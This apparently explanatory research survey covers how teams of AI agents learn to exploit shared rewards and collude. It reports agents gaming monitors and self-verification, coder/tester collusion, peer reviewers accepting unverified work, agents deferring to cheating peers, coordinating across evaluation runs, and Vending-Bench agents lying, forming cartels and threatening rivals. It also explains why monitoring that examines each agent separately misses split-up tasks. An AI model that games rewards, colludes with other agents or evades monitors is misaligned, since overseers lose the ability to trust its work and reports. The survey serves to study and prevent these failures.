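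With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. In the consulting tasks, where ethics meant following principles adapted from Claude's published constitution, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point scale. Single agents also refused more often, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1.

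This is hard to reconcile with the view that a team is just a larger single agent. Shen and colleagues had even given the single agent the list of roles and asked it to simulate the team's discussion. But each consultancy agent saw only its own messages and earlier output, so the roles did not meet the condition of sharing one history. This separation may matter because, in their reading of the transcripts, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns that agents with narrow roles, such as financial projections, did not consider. In the news task, single agents mostly combined a language model with hard-coded safeguards against misinformation, while the organisations mostly used a language model alone.

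The gap varied by model and task. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap in the consulting tasks fell from 0.483 to 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it nearly vanished in the sepsis task but stayed the same in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two GPT models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both set-ups, and GPT-5-mini often failed to format its emails correctly. The experiments gave agents goals through prompts and did not train them on a reward, so they are evidence that a group can behave worse than a single agent running the same model, but not that training on a shared reward causes this.

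### More agents searching

A group has more chances to find a flaw that one agent could exploit alone. If each agent has a 1 in 100 chance of finding it, the chance that at least one of 100 independent agents finds it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63.

The sceptic can reply that one agent making 100 independent attempts has the same chance. Anderson reports results from Anthropic that support this reply. Swarms of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as individual agents did for the same amount of generated text. He adds that coordination probably helps more in real attacks, because many agents can do more before defenders respond. Agents can also learn of each other's findings while they are still working.

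Copies make the search less independent. Suppose the 100 agents fall into ten groups of ten, and the members of a group always find the same flaws. There are then only ten independent searches, and the chance that any agent finds the flaw falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.10. A short trial is therefore more likely to miss it. The average number of agents that find the flaw is still one, because when one copy finds it, all ten in its group do, so many agents use it at once.

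### Checks that fail together

The same dependence weakens review. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 percent of faulty programs. If their mistakes are independent, 1 percent of faulty programs get past both. If the second reviewer misses 80 percent of the faulty programs the first missed, 8 percent get past both.

Different language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

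Using a different type of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one judge of that kind. The cause is unclear, and some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters. All three studies measured ordinary mistakes. Two models could share many of these and still differ in whether they notice or exploit a particular flaw in a reward, so the results are only indirect evidence about common exploitation.

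### Harm that no single transcript shows

When one agent hacks a reward, the evidence is usually in one transcript. If a coding agent and a testing agent exploit a reward together, the coder's transcript would show a bad program and the tester's would show a test with a wrong expected answer. Each looks like an ordinary mistake on its own. A reviewer has to compare the two transcripts to see that the program's wrong output matches the answer the test expects.

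In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for cyber espionage by dividing the campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate agents. Anderson attributes the failure of Anthropic's monitoring to this division and says that, as far as he knows, all current monitoring protocols examine each agent's record separately. The hackers planned the division themselves and were not exploiting a reward, but agents that divided an exploit between them would benefit from the same weakness.

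### Who is responsible

It can be hard to say which agent caused the exploit, even with every transcript available. If either agent leaves out its part, the reward falls from 1 to 0. The difference reward therefore credits each agent with the full 1, and the credits add up to 2. Blame for the harm is just as hard to divide, since either agent could have prevented it.

Designers can stop the exploit without settling the question. If they make the tester always write strict tests, the false answer earns 0 and the coder does best by writing honest code.

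Unclear responsibility within a group may also make agents less careful. In one of the news recommender runs, an agent wrote an evaluation script that favoured misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had built a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the script without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues suggest that each agent assumes ethics is another agent's responsibility, as people in groups sometimes do. They base this on their interpretation of the transcripts and did not test it separately.

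### Agents that object

A group can also be safer than one agent, because a joint exploit fails if any agent it needs refuses to take part. If an exploit needs ten agents and each independently goes along with it 90 percent of the time, all ten do so only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Adding agents therefore makes an exploit that needs all of them less likely to succeed, although it increases the danger from a flaw that any one of them can exploit. Copies of the same agent also weaken this protection, because they tend to agree or refuse together.

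An objection also has little effect if the other agents can finish the task without the agent that raises it. When a single agent in the consulting tasks refused, there was no proposal. In the organisations, other agents ignored emails that raised ethical concerns, stopped writing to the senders, and finished the proposal without them.

Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent in the Hugging Face incident had tried to report or stop the attack. He suggested this may be because agents were unlikely to find the shared message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the agents most likely to object may never have learned what the others were doing.

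## How training can teach agents to exploit a reward together

Reinforcement learning can teach agents a joint exploit without any of them planning it. It makes the actions taken in high-reward runs more likely, regardless of which agent took them or why the reward was high. The resulting behaviour can look planned because each agent's action increases the reward only when combined with another agent's action.

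### The update for a team

Because the probability of a joint action is a product of individual probabilities, its logarithm is a sum, and the REINFORCE update splits into one update per agent:

ψᵢ ← ψᵢ + α (R − b) Σₜ ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ,ₜ | hᵢ,ₜ)

Here ψᵢ stands for agent i's parameters, R is the team's reward for the run, and the sum covers every action that agent i took during it. The baseline b is typically the average reward over several runs of the same task. Training makes actions from above-average runs more likely and those from below-average runs less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, computes the baseline this way.

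The factor R − b is the same for every agent, so after a good run the update makes the coder's program, the tester's tests and the verifier's verdict all more likely, including any that were wrong. Over many runs, the updates to errors that don't affect the reward average out, because these errors turn up in good and bad runs alike, but errors that raise the reward are reinforced.

### One lenient verdict

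Suppose a coder writes programs and a verifier approves or rejects them. The team earns 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, although the designers want correct programs. In five runs of one task, the coder writes the same faulty program each time, and the verifier approves it once. The baseline b is the average reward, 0.2, so R − b is 0.8 in the approved run and −0.2 in the other four.

Suppose one parameter v sets the verifier's chance of approving a faulty program, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), which starts at 20 percent. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p = 0.8 for an approval and −p = −0.2 for a rejection. The approval earned 0.8 more than the average reward, so it adds 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the update. Each rejection earned 0.2 less than average, so it adds (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.04, which also makes approval more likely. Training therefore discourages the rejections even though they were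 correct. The average over the five runs is 0.16. With a step size of 1, v rises from −1.39 to −1.23 and p from 20 to about 23 percent. After thirteen average updates of this kind, p is about 80 percent.

The coder has not changed yet, because it did the same thing in all five runs and the five factors add up to zero, but its incentives have. Suppose a careful program is correct 60 percent of the time, a hasty one is always faulty, and the verifier approves every correct program and a faulty one with probability p. Careful work then earns 0.6 + 0.4p on average and hasty work earns p, a difference of 0.6(1 − p). That difference is 0.48 when p is 20 percent and 0.12 when p is 80 percent. If the trainers also deduct 0.15 for the extra text that careful work takes, hasty work earns more once p passes 75 percent.

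From then on, the coder's haste and the verifier's leniency reinforce each other. Hasty programs give the verifier more faulty work to approve, and its approval rewards the coder for working hastily. The verifier's leniency began as reward hacking by one agent, since it would develop with any coder that makes mistakes. The result is joint exploitation, because the coder's hasty work earns nothing if the verifier rejects it.

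More precise credit assignment would not have stopped this: COMA would credit the lenient verdict with 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

A model that sets tasks and a model that solves them can also drift toward trivial tasks. If both earn reward for every solved task, training reinforces both proposing trivial tasks and solving them. PAIRED avoids this particular problem because it rewards its task generator for the gap between two players' scores, and a task that both can solve leaves no gap.

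### When agents share weights

Developers often run several copies of one model as a team and train them together. There is then only one set of parameters, and the update adds up the contributions of all the agents:

ψ ← ψ + α (R − b) Σᵢ Σₜ ∇log π(aᵢ,ₜ | hᵢ,ₜ)

One lenient verdict makes every copy more lenient the next time it acts as a verifier, including copies in teams that never gained from leniency.

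Sharing weights does not by itself make it easier for agents to start exploiting a reward together. In the coder and tester example, the agents earn 1 if both exploit the reward, 0.6 on average if both work honestly, and 0 if they differ. If one model plays both roles and exploits the reward with probability q in each, independently, its expected reward is q² + 0.6(1 − q)². This rises with q only when q exceeds 0.375, the same threshold as for separate agents. But because both roles share q, one cannot move towards the exploit while the other moves away, and above the threshold training pushes both towards it.

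### A model that judges its own answers

Sharing weights is more dangerous when the model's own verdict is the reward. Let rθ(y) be the score that a model with parameters θ gives to answer y. The expected reward is J(θ) = E[rθ(y)], where the same model writes y, and its gradient has two parts:

∇J = E[rθ(y) ∇log πθ(y)] + E[∇rθ(y)]

The first term makes highly scored answers more likely, and the second raises the scores of answers the model already gives. If the training method treats each score as a fixed number, the update omits the second term, but changes to the shared weights can still lead the model to give the same answer a higher score.

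In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Command R7B, a Cohere model, on prompts with explicit requirements, such as a length limit or a forbidden word. Another model had turned each prompt into a checklist, and the reward was the share of items that the verifier marked as satisfied. They tested the trained model on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check exactly.

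In the simplest version, Command R7B both generated and verified the answers. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent in 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse". The verifier accepts nearly every answer, so poor answers get the same reward as good ones and the generator no longer learns what to improve.

They also ran a version in which the initial model served as a fixed verifier. After 200 steps the score was 73.83 percent, almost exactly where it had started. The runs differ in length, so the comparison with joint training is not exact, but it suggests that most of the damage came from training the verifier along with the generator. Larger, separate verifiers raised the score to between 84 and 85 percent after 500 steps.

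Dash and colleagues tried to stabilise the shared model by taking several verdicts per item, training the verifier on examples with known labels, and penalising "yes" votes on answers that had failed overall. The best version reached 77.02 percent, but it ran for only 100 steps, so this does not establish that the model would avoid the collapse over 400 steps.

A verifier rewarded for being right can also help the generator get worse. *V₁* (2026) describes this in a set-up where one model solves coding problems and then scores pairs of its own solutions. Real tests determine both rewards, so an empty solution earns nothing for generation but is very easy to judge correctly. Suppose the model solves a hard problem correctly one time in ten and judges its attempts correctly six times in ten. If both roles count equally, honest attempts earn 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 on average, while empty ones earn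 0 + 1 = 1. *V₁* addresses this by training the verifier only on pairs that contain at least one correct solution, so a batch of empty answers yields no verification reward. With this and other corrections, joint training raised first-attempt accuracy on three benchmarks by 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points over training on generation alone.

### Coders and test writers

For code, a test writer often acts as the verifier, and it is easy to reward it for the wrong thing. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) present CURE, a method that trains one model to write both programs and tests. They warn against rewarding a test simply because all correct programs pass it, since a test that accepts every program would then earn the full reward.

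CURE's reward depends on the faulty programs too. A test that accepts every correct program earns one point for each faulty program it rejects. A test that rejects any correct program loses one point for each faulty program it accepts. With six correct and ten faulty programs, a test that accepts all sixteen earns 0, and one that accepts the six correct programs and rejects eight faulty ones earns 8. The existing tests in the training data determine which programs count as correct, so the model cannot change that standard by writing lenient tests.

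To see how much harm the naive reward does, Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, used it to train a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as both coder and test writer. Their preferred reward measures how much a test's result reveals about a program's correctness. A test that every program passes reveals nothing and earns 0. A test that mostly passes the worse programs also earns 0.

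Average accuracy over five coding benchmarks rose from 30.18 percent before training to 35.94 percent with this reward. It reached 33.91 percent with the naive reward and 33.51 percent when the model was trained only as a coder. Two full runs of the preferred method differed by 0.61 points, so the naive reward's shortfall of about 2 points looks real, but its 0.4-point advantage over coder-only training may be noise.

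This result is far milder than the 19-point fall in Dash and colleagues' experiment, probably because Nunez and Najafirad always scored the coder with existing tests. A lenient test writer wasted its part of the training, but it could not give bad code a high reward. In Dash and colleagues' simplest version, the lenient judge itself set the generator's reward. The two experiments used different tasks and models, so this explanation is an inference from their designs.

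Using separate models does not solve the problem by itself either. In Wang and colleagues' Code-A1 system, the coder's reward is the share of tests it passes. When there are no earlier failures to retest, half of the test writer's reward is for valid tests and half is for the share of tests that the code fails. If trivial tests raise the pass rate from 50 to 100 percent, the coder gains 0.5 and the test writer, as a separate model, loses 0.25. A single model that received both rewards would gain 0.25 overall, which is the arithmetic behind their warning about self-collusion.

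When Wang and colleagues rewarded the test writer only for validity, it drifted towards trivial tests even though it had its own weights. When they rewarded it only for making code fail, training became unstable, and a combined score for the accuracy and bug-finding power of its tests fell from 7.14 to 3.94. So at least part of the benefit that might seem to come from separate weights came from the opposed rewards.

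With the smallest model, Code-A1 averaged 56.95 percent on code generation, against 55.88 percent for a single model in both roles. This comparison does not measure self-collusion, because the researchers had stopped the single model from seeing the code it was testing in order to prevent self-collusion.

Training can also teach agents to check properly. Luo and colleagues used such training to cut collusion, as they define it, from 65.0 to 1.0 percent of episodes.

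### A team under a weak monitor

The experiment closest to a team with a misspecified shared reward is Park's Stanford course project, *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*. Park trained three Llama-3.1-8B agents to solve coding problems in a group chat. Each agent had its own small set of trainable weights on top of a shared, frozen model. Park told the agents that the chat was private, but a weaker model, Llama-3.2-3B, read the chat and the final code and set the reward, from 0 to 1, without ever seeing the tests.

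Park compared three ways of dividing the reward. Under the joint rule, every agent received the team's whole score. Under a counterfactual rule modelled on COMA, each agent received the team's score minus the score after Park replaced only that agent's contribution with a fresh sample. Under the attribution rule, the monitor graded each agent directly. Park also trained a single agent for comparison. Park ran each version five times for 240 steps on 200 training problems, then tested it on 50 new ones.

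| Version | Share of code that passed the tests | Monitor's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Team, joint | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Team, counterfactual | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |
| Team, attribution | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |

The ranges are standard errors over the five runs. The gap, which measures how far the monitor overrated the code, was much larger under the joint and attribution rules than under the counterfactual rule. The evidence that teams exploit the monitor more than a single agent does is weak, because the difference between 0.25 and 0.16 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.11.

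The monitor's comments help explain the gap. The monitor gave 0.8 to code that failed every test and praised the team's discussion and peer review. On another problem it gave 0.8 to a function that missed overlapping matches. A simple text classifier could predict from the chat alone, well above chance, whether an episode had a large or small gap. The agents had apparently learned to write conversations that this monitor scored highly.

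Park also replaced one trained agent at a time with the untrained model, and the monitor's score barely changed. The high scores therefore did not depend on any one agent's trained behaviour, which counts against joint exploitation under the partner test. The teams may have learned a style that each member could produce alone, which would be parallel exploitation under a shared reward.

The success of the counterfactual rule is harder to explain, since it measures an agent's effect on the monitor's score and not on the code. A persuasive message that raises the score should earn credit whether or not the program works. Park's explanation is that an agent's marginal effect tracks real progress more closely than a grade does. The update may also have affected the result. By Park's description, it multiplies an agent's credit by an advantage that the whole team shares. If both are negative,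 their product is positive, so the update strengthens a contribution that lowered the score in a below-average run. It is unclear how often this happened or whether it helped or hurt the result.

Park also reports that the effect of the rule grows with training, but it hardly grew on the new problems. Between steps 120 and 240, the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.03 under the counterfactual rule and from 0.31 to 0.25 under attribution, so the difference between the two rules stayed about the same. Because the project covered one pair of models and one type of task, it is a good reason to study how teams divide a reward but weak evidence for choosing a rule.

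### Learning to keep prices high

Economists have studied for longer whether learning alone can produce collusion. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) describes simulations of sellers that used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation and adjusts the estimate after every sale. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they learned to charge more than competitive prices. They also learned to answer a price cut with a period of low prices before gradually returning to high ones.

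The two shops described earlier each earn 10 a week if both prices are high, 6 if both are low, and 15 for undercutting the other. If each shop's program remembers last week's prices, it can learn that a week of earning 15 tends to come before many weeks of earning 6. To learn this, it needs only its own profits and the prices it sees.

Later work disputed how general the result is. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found that it depends on how the programs learn. Suppose, for example, that each program keeps one estimate per price and updates only the estimate for the price it charged. Both tried the low price when the other was also charging it, so both estimate that it earns 6. If they then happen to charge the high price at the same time, they each earn 10 and keep charging it. Their estimates for the low price stay at 6, even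 though undercutting would now earn 15. A program that also calculated what the other price would have earned would cut its price to earn 15, and both programs would soon be back to earning 6. In the first case, prices stay high because the programs have learned too little, rather than because undercutting would be punished.

Language models may reach high prices faster. Ghaemi's survey, *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, reports prices 15 to 25 percent above the competitive level in experiments without direct communication. According to the survey, coordination is very stable with two sellers, less stable with three or four, and hard to sustain with five or more. Language models learn a good deal about markets from their general training, so these results reveal less than Calvano and co-authors' simulations about what agents can learn from reward alone.

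Sellers differ from a team in how they are rewarded. Each seller has its own, correctly specified reward and can gain by undercutting the others, so high prices last only if the sellers punish undercutting or fail to notice the opportunity. Members of a team with a shared reward have no such incentive, because any move that lowers the team's reward lowers their own. A joint exploit may be hard for a team to discover, but once the agents have learned it, it needs no enforcement. The fragility of large cartels therefore gives little reason to expect that joint exploits in large teams will be fragile too.

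### Training to work under other agents

Training on a reward can also teach agents a general habit that causes problems later. AI developers train models to serve as subagents, which carry out parts of a task for another agent, the orchestrator. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes this training played an important role in making its agents defer to one another before the Hugging Face incident. In that incident, one agent gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue.

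Policy gradient training could teach a model to go along with other agents that are cheating, even without a misspecified team reward. In subagent training, following the orchestrator's message usually leads to a finished task and a high reward, so the update strengthens the model's tendency to act on messages from other agents. If nearly all the messages in training are legitimate, the model has few chances to learn when to refuse, or how to tell an orchestrator with authority from an agent that has none. The habit may serve the intended objective throughout training and fail only when the messages come from agents that are cheating.

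The evidence for this cause is still indirect. Anderson gives OpenAI's conclusion but no comparison with a similar model that had not received the training. The agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have followed their peers because the peers offered one.

A case from another company could help distinguish between the explanations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across evaluation runs. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training but says this is unconfirmed. If it does, the case fits OpenAI's explanation. Otherwise, some other part of training can produce the same behaviour, which Anderson would find more worrying because it could mean models learn to coordinate as a general strategy.

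### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

There is better evidence about cause from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses. Claude models in the simulation lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. According to Anderson, Anthropic traced this behaviour to training specific to business and training meant to make the model resistant to hostile agents. When Anthropic left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared.

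Removing a suspected cause and seeing the effect disappear is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of an incident. But it doesn't show which kind of training mattered, or whether both were needed. It also doesn't show that the models had earned reward for forming cartels. They might have learned a ruthless style of business in which cartels were one tactic among several, which would fit the lies and the unpaid refunds.

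As in the pricing programs' cartels, each agent in these cartels pursues its own profit. But if the developers want an agent that makes money within the law, profit is a misspecified reward, because an agent can increase it through illegal deals. By contrast, developers have good reason to want agents that resist hostile agents, particularly if subagent training has made their models too willing to follow others.

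## When agents check each other's work

Agents can also learn to exploit a reward together while their weights stay fixed, because each one remembers what its earlier behaviour earned. The clearest experiments concern peer review, where two agents judge each other's work. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) designed the basic game in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*. Luo and colleagues used the same game when they trained agents to reject unverified work, and a third project used it to study what keeps the collusion going once it has started.

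### A log too long to send

Alice and Bob, two agents running on the same model, work through ten episodes and remember all the earlier ones. In each episode, each agent does its own task, such as checking a Python function against its specification or querying a database. The agents then exchange short messages for five rounds, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. Afterwards they see their reward and whether each verdict was right, and each writes a private note on what it learned.

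An agent may accept only after receiving a complete, unsummarised log of the other agent's tool calls. Each message can hold 200 characters, so five rounds carry about 1,000. The logs averaged 5,289 characters, according to Rzeczpospolita, a Polish newspaper that reported on the study. An agent that follows the rule must therefore reject.

The reward favours accepting work that the rule says to reject. Both agents receive 10 points for each of the two verdicts that matches the true quality of the work. Because the work is usually correct, an agent that obeys the rule usually learns that its verdict was wrong. Luo and colleagues quote one agent, which had written itself this note by the fourth episode: "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". The agent then accepted the work and was told that this verdict was correct.

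Across ten models, both agents accepted each other's work without the log at least once in 93.6 percent of runs. Rzeczpospolita reports that they did so in 66 percent of all episodes. The practice became the norm in 79 percent of runs, meaning that it began by the sixth episode and then lapsed at most once. It never appeared in the first episode, and it disappeared when the researchers removed the agents' memory.

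The researchers call every episode of this kind collusive, but the name "mutual acceptance" leaves open whether the agents cooperated.

### Three routes to mutual acceptance

Some pairs colluded explicitly. According to Rzeczpospolita, pairs of Gemini 3.7 Flash agents did this in 90 percent of trials, noting that the log would not fit and agreeing to accept each other's work to earn 20 points.

In other pairs, one agent accepted first and earned the reward, and its partner then lowered its own standard. This route, which comes closest to copied exploitation, was typical of GPT-5.6 Luna, at 62.5 percent. The most common route with Claude Opus 4.6, at 68 percent, was parallel exploitation, in which both agents silently and separately decided that they could ignore the rule.

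The mix varies even between related models. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) used a language model to look for open agreements in 45 runs with three newer or smaller models. An agreement counted only if both agents made commitments and one commitment answered the other. Nine runs qualified, five with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and four with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All 15 runs with GPT-6 Luna reached mutual acceptance, but none qualified.

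### Why accepting pays

Agents that make an open agreement may not have needed one. Let p be the probability that the other agent's work is correct. Without the log, accepting earns an average reward of 10p and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), so accepting earns more whenever p is above 1/2.

When p is about 0.87, as in the experiments by Luo and colleagues, each agent earns an average of 2.6 points if both reject, 10 if only one accepts, and 17.4 if both accept. Unlike the coder and tester in the earlier example, these agents don't have to pass a threshold before breaking the rule increases their reward.

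An obvious remedy is to penalise an agent that accepts faulty work. To find out how large the penalty must be, score a right verdict +1 and a wrong one −1, and subtract a further λ for accepting faulty work. Accepting without the log then earns p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) on average, and rejecting earns (1 − p) − p. Accepting still pays more as long as

λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

At p = 0.87 the limit is about 11, which corresponds to a penalty of about 57 points in the game, where a right verdict earns 10. The limit rises to 36 at p = 0.95 and 196 at p = 0.99, and it grows without bound as p approaches 1. A competent partner seldom hands over faulty work, so an agent that accepts everything seldom incurs the penalty. Agents therefore gain more from not checking each other as they get better at their tasks.

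A penalty for accepting without the log does not have this problem. Suppose the penalty deducts c points for each such acceptance, whether or not the work is correct. Accepting then earns 10p − c, and rejecting earns more once c exceeds 20p − 10. This threshold is 7.4 points at p = 0.87 and never more than 10.

The incentive explains the direction of the drift better than its size. Luo and colleagues calculated rates for the ten original models on ten of the fifty task sequences:

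| Model | Episodes with mutual acceptance | Own tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 86.0% |

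Models that solved more of their tasks tended to accept more often, but the correlation is only about 0.46, and ten models are too few to rule out chance. Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash faced almost the same incentive but behaved very differently.

Another test by Shi and colleagues suggests that simple reward seeking doesn't explain the behaviour. When they rewarded acceptance itself, mutual acceptance with Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72 percent to zero, Rzeczpospolita reports. An agent that simply maximised reward would have accepted more. According to the newspaper, the model broke the rule only when it could justify doing so by the larger aim of judging the work correctly. A reward for approval may also have looked like an obvious temptation. Either way, a reward that seems to measure the right thing may undermine a rule more effectively than a crude reward does.

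Luo and colleagues found that, in the published runs, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note loosening the rule before they first accepted without the log. Agents that were still rejecting accepted in the next episode 63.8 percent of the time after such a note, and 11.4 percent after any other note. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2 and 0 percent. The notes predict the next verdict well, though they may record a change of mind rather than cause it.

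### What keeps the habit going

If the reward alone caused mutual acceptance, removing the reward should end it. Cahyono tested this by saving each pair's history at its second mutual acceptance and resuming it under different conditions. He used 15 histories from each of three models, with only code-checking tasks and two rounds of messages instead of five. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

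| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with explanation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pairs that never had a reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

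Pairs that had never received a reward followed the rule in all 450 episodes. So the agents needed the reward and its feedback to start accepting, but not to continue. Explicitly telling the agents that rewards had ended changed little in two of the three models. Pairs that had begun with an open agreement did not revoke it.

The penalty applied to every acceptance without the log. At 10 points, it was large enough that an agent acting alone would do better to reject, whatever the value of p, so its weak effect needs explaining. If each agent was penalised only for its own acceptances, as the wording of the explanation suggests, and p was again 0.87, two agents that both accepted would still earn 7.4 points each. If only one switched to rejecting, it would earn 10, but if both switched, each would earn only 2.6. With these rewards, the agents would be in the same position as the two shops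 with high prices, so continuing to accept could be tacit collusion. Or the agents may never have worked out why their reward had fallen, since this part of the experiment lasted only four episodes.

Replacing one partner helps to separate these explanations. Cahyono stopped the reward and wiped one agent's memory, in effect replacing it with a newcomer. The newcomer never accepted. The agent that kept its memory still accepted in 73 percent of its verdicts with GPT-6 Luna, 99 percent with DeepSeek and 56 percent with Gemini. The DeepSeek agents plainly did not need anything in return to keep accepting. The GPT-6 Luna and Gemini agents had accepted more often with their old partners, in 88 and 100 percent of verdicts respectively, so the partner's behaviour did affect them. But much of their habit persisted even when the partner never accepted.

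When the reward continued after the replacement, mutual acceptance usually returned. Within five episodes, half of the GPT-6 Luna pairs with one experienced agent had accepted each other's work at least twice, compared with 2 of 15 pairs in which both agents were new. For Gemini, the counts were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. All DeepSeek pairs reached this threshold, even when both agents were new. Mutual acceptance also returned in 69 of 90 pairs in which the newcomer was a different model. In most cases, the experienced agent was already accepting its partner's work, so only the newcomer still had to start, and the experienced agent probably did not need to persuade it.

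### Where the habit is stored

Wiping both agents' memories ended mutual acceptance in every history, but wiping only part of them often did not. When Cahyono deleted the agents' past messages to each other, mutual acceptance fell to zero with GPT-6 Luna and to 45 percent with Gemini, but stayed at 100 percent with DeepSeek. Deleting the private notes had little effect with any of the three. Such notes mark the start of the habit in other models, but they are apparently not needed to sustain it, perhaps because the agents also remember their verdicts and the reasons they gave.

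A smaller test suggests that mutual acceptance persists because agents remember being rewarded for it. After the reward had stopped, Cahyono limited the memory of GPT-6 Luna agents from five histories to their last five episodes. Mutual acceptance occurred in 6 of the next 25 episodes and in none of the following 25, as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. With full memory, the rate stayed at 18 of 25 in both periods. The agents' more recent, unrewarded acceptances were not enough to sustain the behaviour.

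Single agents can show this kind of persistence too. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes single agents that played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of earlier games and a way to find the hidden answer. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. Models can also drift towards leniency without a reward. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, asked single models to check mathematical solutions that humans had verified as correct. When a model had already checked and repaired a different solution in an earlier exchange, its rate of false alarms fell by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points. The models had become less ready to report an error, with no detectable improvement in telling right from wrong. In Cahyono's game, however, the pairs that never received a reward did not drift, so this effect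 cannot explain much of the drift there.

His results probably overstate how persistent the habit is in general, because he saved only histories in which it had formed within ten episodes. The type of task also matters. When GPT-6 Luna agents knew the reward had stopped, they accepted each other's work in 56 percent of episodes in the coding tasks, but in only 1 of 25 episodes in a pilot with database queries.

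### Rewarding the evidence

Luo and colleagues tried to change the agents instead of their surroundings. Their method, PROVE, trains a model in the same game with a different reward. The agents still see the original points and feedback, but the training algorithm scores each verdict by the evidence behind it:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |
| Complete log, verdict right | +1 | +1 |
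| Complete log, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |

Without the log, rejecting scores one point more than accepting whatever the value of p, so the incentive to reject does not weaken as agents become more competent. An agent that obtains the log and judges the work correctly earns +1 instead of 0, so rejecting everything is not the best policy. A simple program splits the log into 50-character pieces and counts it as received if at least 99 percent of them appear verbatim in the messages.

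The training also credits each of an agent's actions separately. A verdict receives its own score. A message receives the average score of both agents' verdicts, since it affects what each of them can check. A private note receives the score of the agent's next verdict. The steps of the agent's own task receive +1 if its answer was right and −1 if it was wrong.

Suppose an agent plays the same sequence of tasks four times without receiving the log. In one run it accepts in the second and third episodes, for a total of −2. In each of the other three it accepts only in the third episode, for a total of −1. Those three runs beat the average of −1.25, so ordinary GRPO strengthens everything in them, including the improper acceptance. PROVE compares each verdict only with the verdicts from the same episode in the other runs. It discourages the acceptance in the second episode, where the other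 runs scored 0. In the third episode all four scores are equal, so PROVE neither strengthens nor weakens the verdicts. The method therefore learns only from episodes in which at least one run does not accept.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 runs of six episodes and tested it on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each. After training, mutual acceptance fell from 65.0 to 1.0 percent of episodes, and individual acceptances without the log fell from 72.5 to 5.5 percent of verdicts. The share of tasks the agents solved barely changed, from 87.0 to 86.5 percent.

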